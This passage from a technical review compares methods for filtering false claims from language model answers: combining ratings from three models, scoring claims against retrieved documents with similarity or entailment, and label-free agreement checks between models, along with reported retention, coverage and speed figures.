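Their experiments with 15 open-weight models are consistent with this. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). Yet the different-family pairs jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly below the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, different-family pairs did slightly worse, jointly accepting 8.9% of false claims compared with 8.4%.

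When the models gave their verdicts as text, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary text, because the tests pair each claim with its opposite, which makes half of the claims false. Even so, agreement between two models does not prove that a claim is true.

### Ratings from three models

Noh and colleagues used several models in a simpler way, by asking each one how likely a claim is to be true. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 the original prompt and a claim, and had each model reply with a number between 0 and 1. The instructions defined 1.0 as certainly true, 0.4 to 0.6 as uncertain and 0.0 as false. If $p_m(c)$ is model $m$'s rating of claim $c$, the combined score is

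$$p(c) = \sum_{m=1}^{3} w_m\,p_m(c)$$

where the weights $w_m$ are not negative and add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ratings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give a score of 0.73.

The program uses labelled responses to choose a separate set of weights for each group of responses. For each candidate set, it finds the threshold that keeps a required share of the true claims, then measures how many false claims also pass. It chooses the set that lets the fewest false claims through. The filter then applies the product rule described earlier to the combined scores.

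The three models differed greatly in which false medical claims they identified as false, so combining them could plausibly help. Retention rose when Noh and colleagues added a second model and again when they added a third, and the fitted weights did better than a plain average. Showing each model all of a response's claims at once made little difference.

On the medical answers, the same filter was also tested with a frequency score. At a 90% target, both versions had coverage between 89% and 91% in every risk group.

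| Risk of false claims | Retention with three models' ratings | Retention with frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 52% | 49% |
| Medium | 46% | 46% |
| High | 41% | 36% |

At a 95% target, the ratings kept one to five percentage points more than the frequency score. This gain is modest, and part of the three-point gain in the low-risk group may come from coverage being two points lower.

This is weaker evidence about self-consistent errors than it seems. The frequency score appears to come from the same sampling process as SelfCheckGPT's scores, which used samples from Llama-3.3-70B rather than from the model that wrote the answers. So the comparison is between samples from one outside model and ratings from three.

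In the earlier comparison, SelfCheckGPT's samples came from an outside model, Llama, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's repetition of its own mistakes can't fully explain the low coverage. Errors that both models make, a scoring rule that rarely penalizes a claim, and faulty labels could all have contributed.

The ratings have a clearer advantage in speed. Scoring one biography took 1.2 seconds with the ratings, 3.25 seconds with SelfCheckGPT and 19.3 seconds with the graph version of FactSelfCheck, which has to build a knowledge graph from each sample. For 500 biographies, that is about 10 minutes, 27 minutes and 2 hours 41 minutes. Noh and colleagues mention only Llama-3.3-70B when describing the timing test, so the 1.2 seconds may cover only one model's ratings. Running three models in parallel should take little longer but would cost more. The times also exclude labelling responses for calibration.

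### Checking claims against documents

A document can contradict a false claim even if every language model repeats it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before it writes. The retrieved documents can also help score the model's claims. Three studies from 2026 combined this approach with conformal filtering. They judged claims by whether the evidence supported them, so coverage here means the share of filtered responses with no unsupported claim.

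Rehman and Yeh, in their September study, scored claims by similarity. A program compares embeddings of the question, the claim and each document to measure how close they are in meaning. The score of claim $c$ is

$$R(c) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{d}\ \text{sim}(q,d)\,\text{sim}(c,d)\Big)$$

where $d$ ranges over the retrieved documents and $q$ is the user's question. A document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim contributes 0.72. The score measures whether a relevant document discusses the same things as the claim, which is not the same as supporting it. A claim with the wrong date can be almost as similar to the document as a claim with the right one.

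The system searched up to three times per question, using earlier results to write new queries. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. At a 95% target, the filter kept only 4% to 31% of claims, and only 10% to 51% of answers had any content left. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on questions from Google searches, where only 72% of the few non-empty answers were fully supported.

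In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), the same researchers, Rehman and Yeh, let the model decide after each search whether to search again, up to the same limit of three. The score was the same except that $q$ was now the query that had found the document. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions each from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. The last three columns are for a 95% target.

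| Model and dataset | Fully supported without filter | Non-empty answers | Retention | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 12% | 91% |
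| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 39% | 95% |

The newer model lost at least as much text. On Natural Questions, filtering left about four in five answers from each model empty, although nearly two thirds of the answers had been fully supported, and the similarity score did not distinguish those from the rest.

The small calibration sets made these losses worse. With 30 labelled answers, a 95% target puts the threshold at the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, so a single high-scoring error can determine how much the filter deletes. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% reduced the share of non-empty answers from 67% to 36%. A larger calibration set would probably make this drop less abrupt.

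### Better scores from the same documents

In their March study, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of scoring claims against a reference text. They assumed that retrieval always finds a text sufficient to answer the question, so their results apply to nearly ideal conditions. They tested the methods on biographies, maths problems and Google search questions.

References helped most before any filtering. All the models tested were more likely to give a sufficiently correct answer when they had the reference text. On biographies of obscure people, the small Qwen3-4B with a reference did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better evidence at the writing stage can add true claims, which no filter can do. However, Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval, although beneficial, can make answers less consistent across different versions of a prompt.

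Chen and colleagues scored the claims with either entailment models or ratings from larger language models. One entailment method compared a claim with the whole reference text. Another compared it with each sentence and averaged the results, leaving out neutral sentences. A stricter version required at least one supporting sentence and no contradicting ones.

Comparing the claim with the whole text worked at least as well as the language models' ratings, even though the entailment model had only 184 million parameters. Chen and colleagues say it took over 100 times less computation. Their own estimates for text of equal length imply a factor of about 29 compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67 compared with Qwen3-8B. Both factors would exceed 100 if the language model rated each claim five times, as it did in some of their tests.

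Filters kept more true claims when the language model rating the claims was given the reference, when it gave a number instead of a yes or no, and when the program combined several ratings. Asking the model to reason step by step or highlight its evidence did not reliably help. Larger models did not always give better ratings. Qwen3-0.6B was as good as the 32-billion-parameter version at preserving enough information to answer the question.

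All the scorers kept few true claims at high targets, and many responses ended up empty. An empty response is a clear failure in this experiment because the reference contained the information needed to answer.

The guarantee also failed when the inputs changed. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and tested them on text from smaller models. Coverage sometimes fell below the target, especially for maths problems and when the target was strict. Filters using some entailment scores still met the target on Qwen3-4B's text, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they were less reliable on text from other models.

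In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. Coverage fell sharply as the share of falsehoods grew, even though the scorers had the reference text. Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration data restored coverage if their share was at least as high as in the test data, but it left many more responses empty. If the developer underestimated the share, coverage stayed well below the target.

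None of the three studies calculated a recurrence score for the same answers, so they don't show whether documents allow higher retention than sampling at equal coverage. Self-consistent errors are probably not the only obstacle to a strict target, because filters using similarity or entailment scores also had to delete most of the text, and those scores don't depend on how often a model repeats a claim. Both kinds of filter have difficulty because a few false claims get very high scores.

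### When sampling is still a reasonable choice

Sampling is most useful when no suitable documents exist, or searching them would cost too much, and the developer can use only one model, for example because privacy rules forbid sending the text elsewhere. A developer who can use other models can take a plain average of their ratings, which needs neither documents nor labels.

Without labels, a developer can't calibrate a filter or measure its coverage. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs two models but no labels. The developer asks both models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. In their tests, the check showed that at least 11% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The check misses cases where both models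 accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the share of accepted claims that are false.

Some developers may need only a ranking of claims for people to check. Recurrence scores rank false claims below true ones much better than chance, and FactSelfCheck's list of suspicious facts modestly helped GPT-4o correct a text. An editor with time to check five claims in a 27-claim biography should usually find more errors among the five with the lowest scores than among five chosen at random. It would also be sensible to check a few important claims with high scores, such as a dose or a legal deadline, because an error that the model always repeats will also get a high score.
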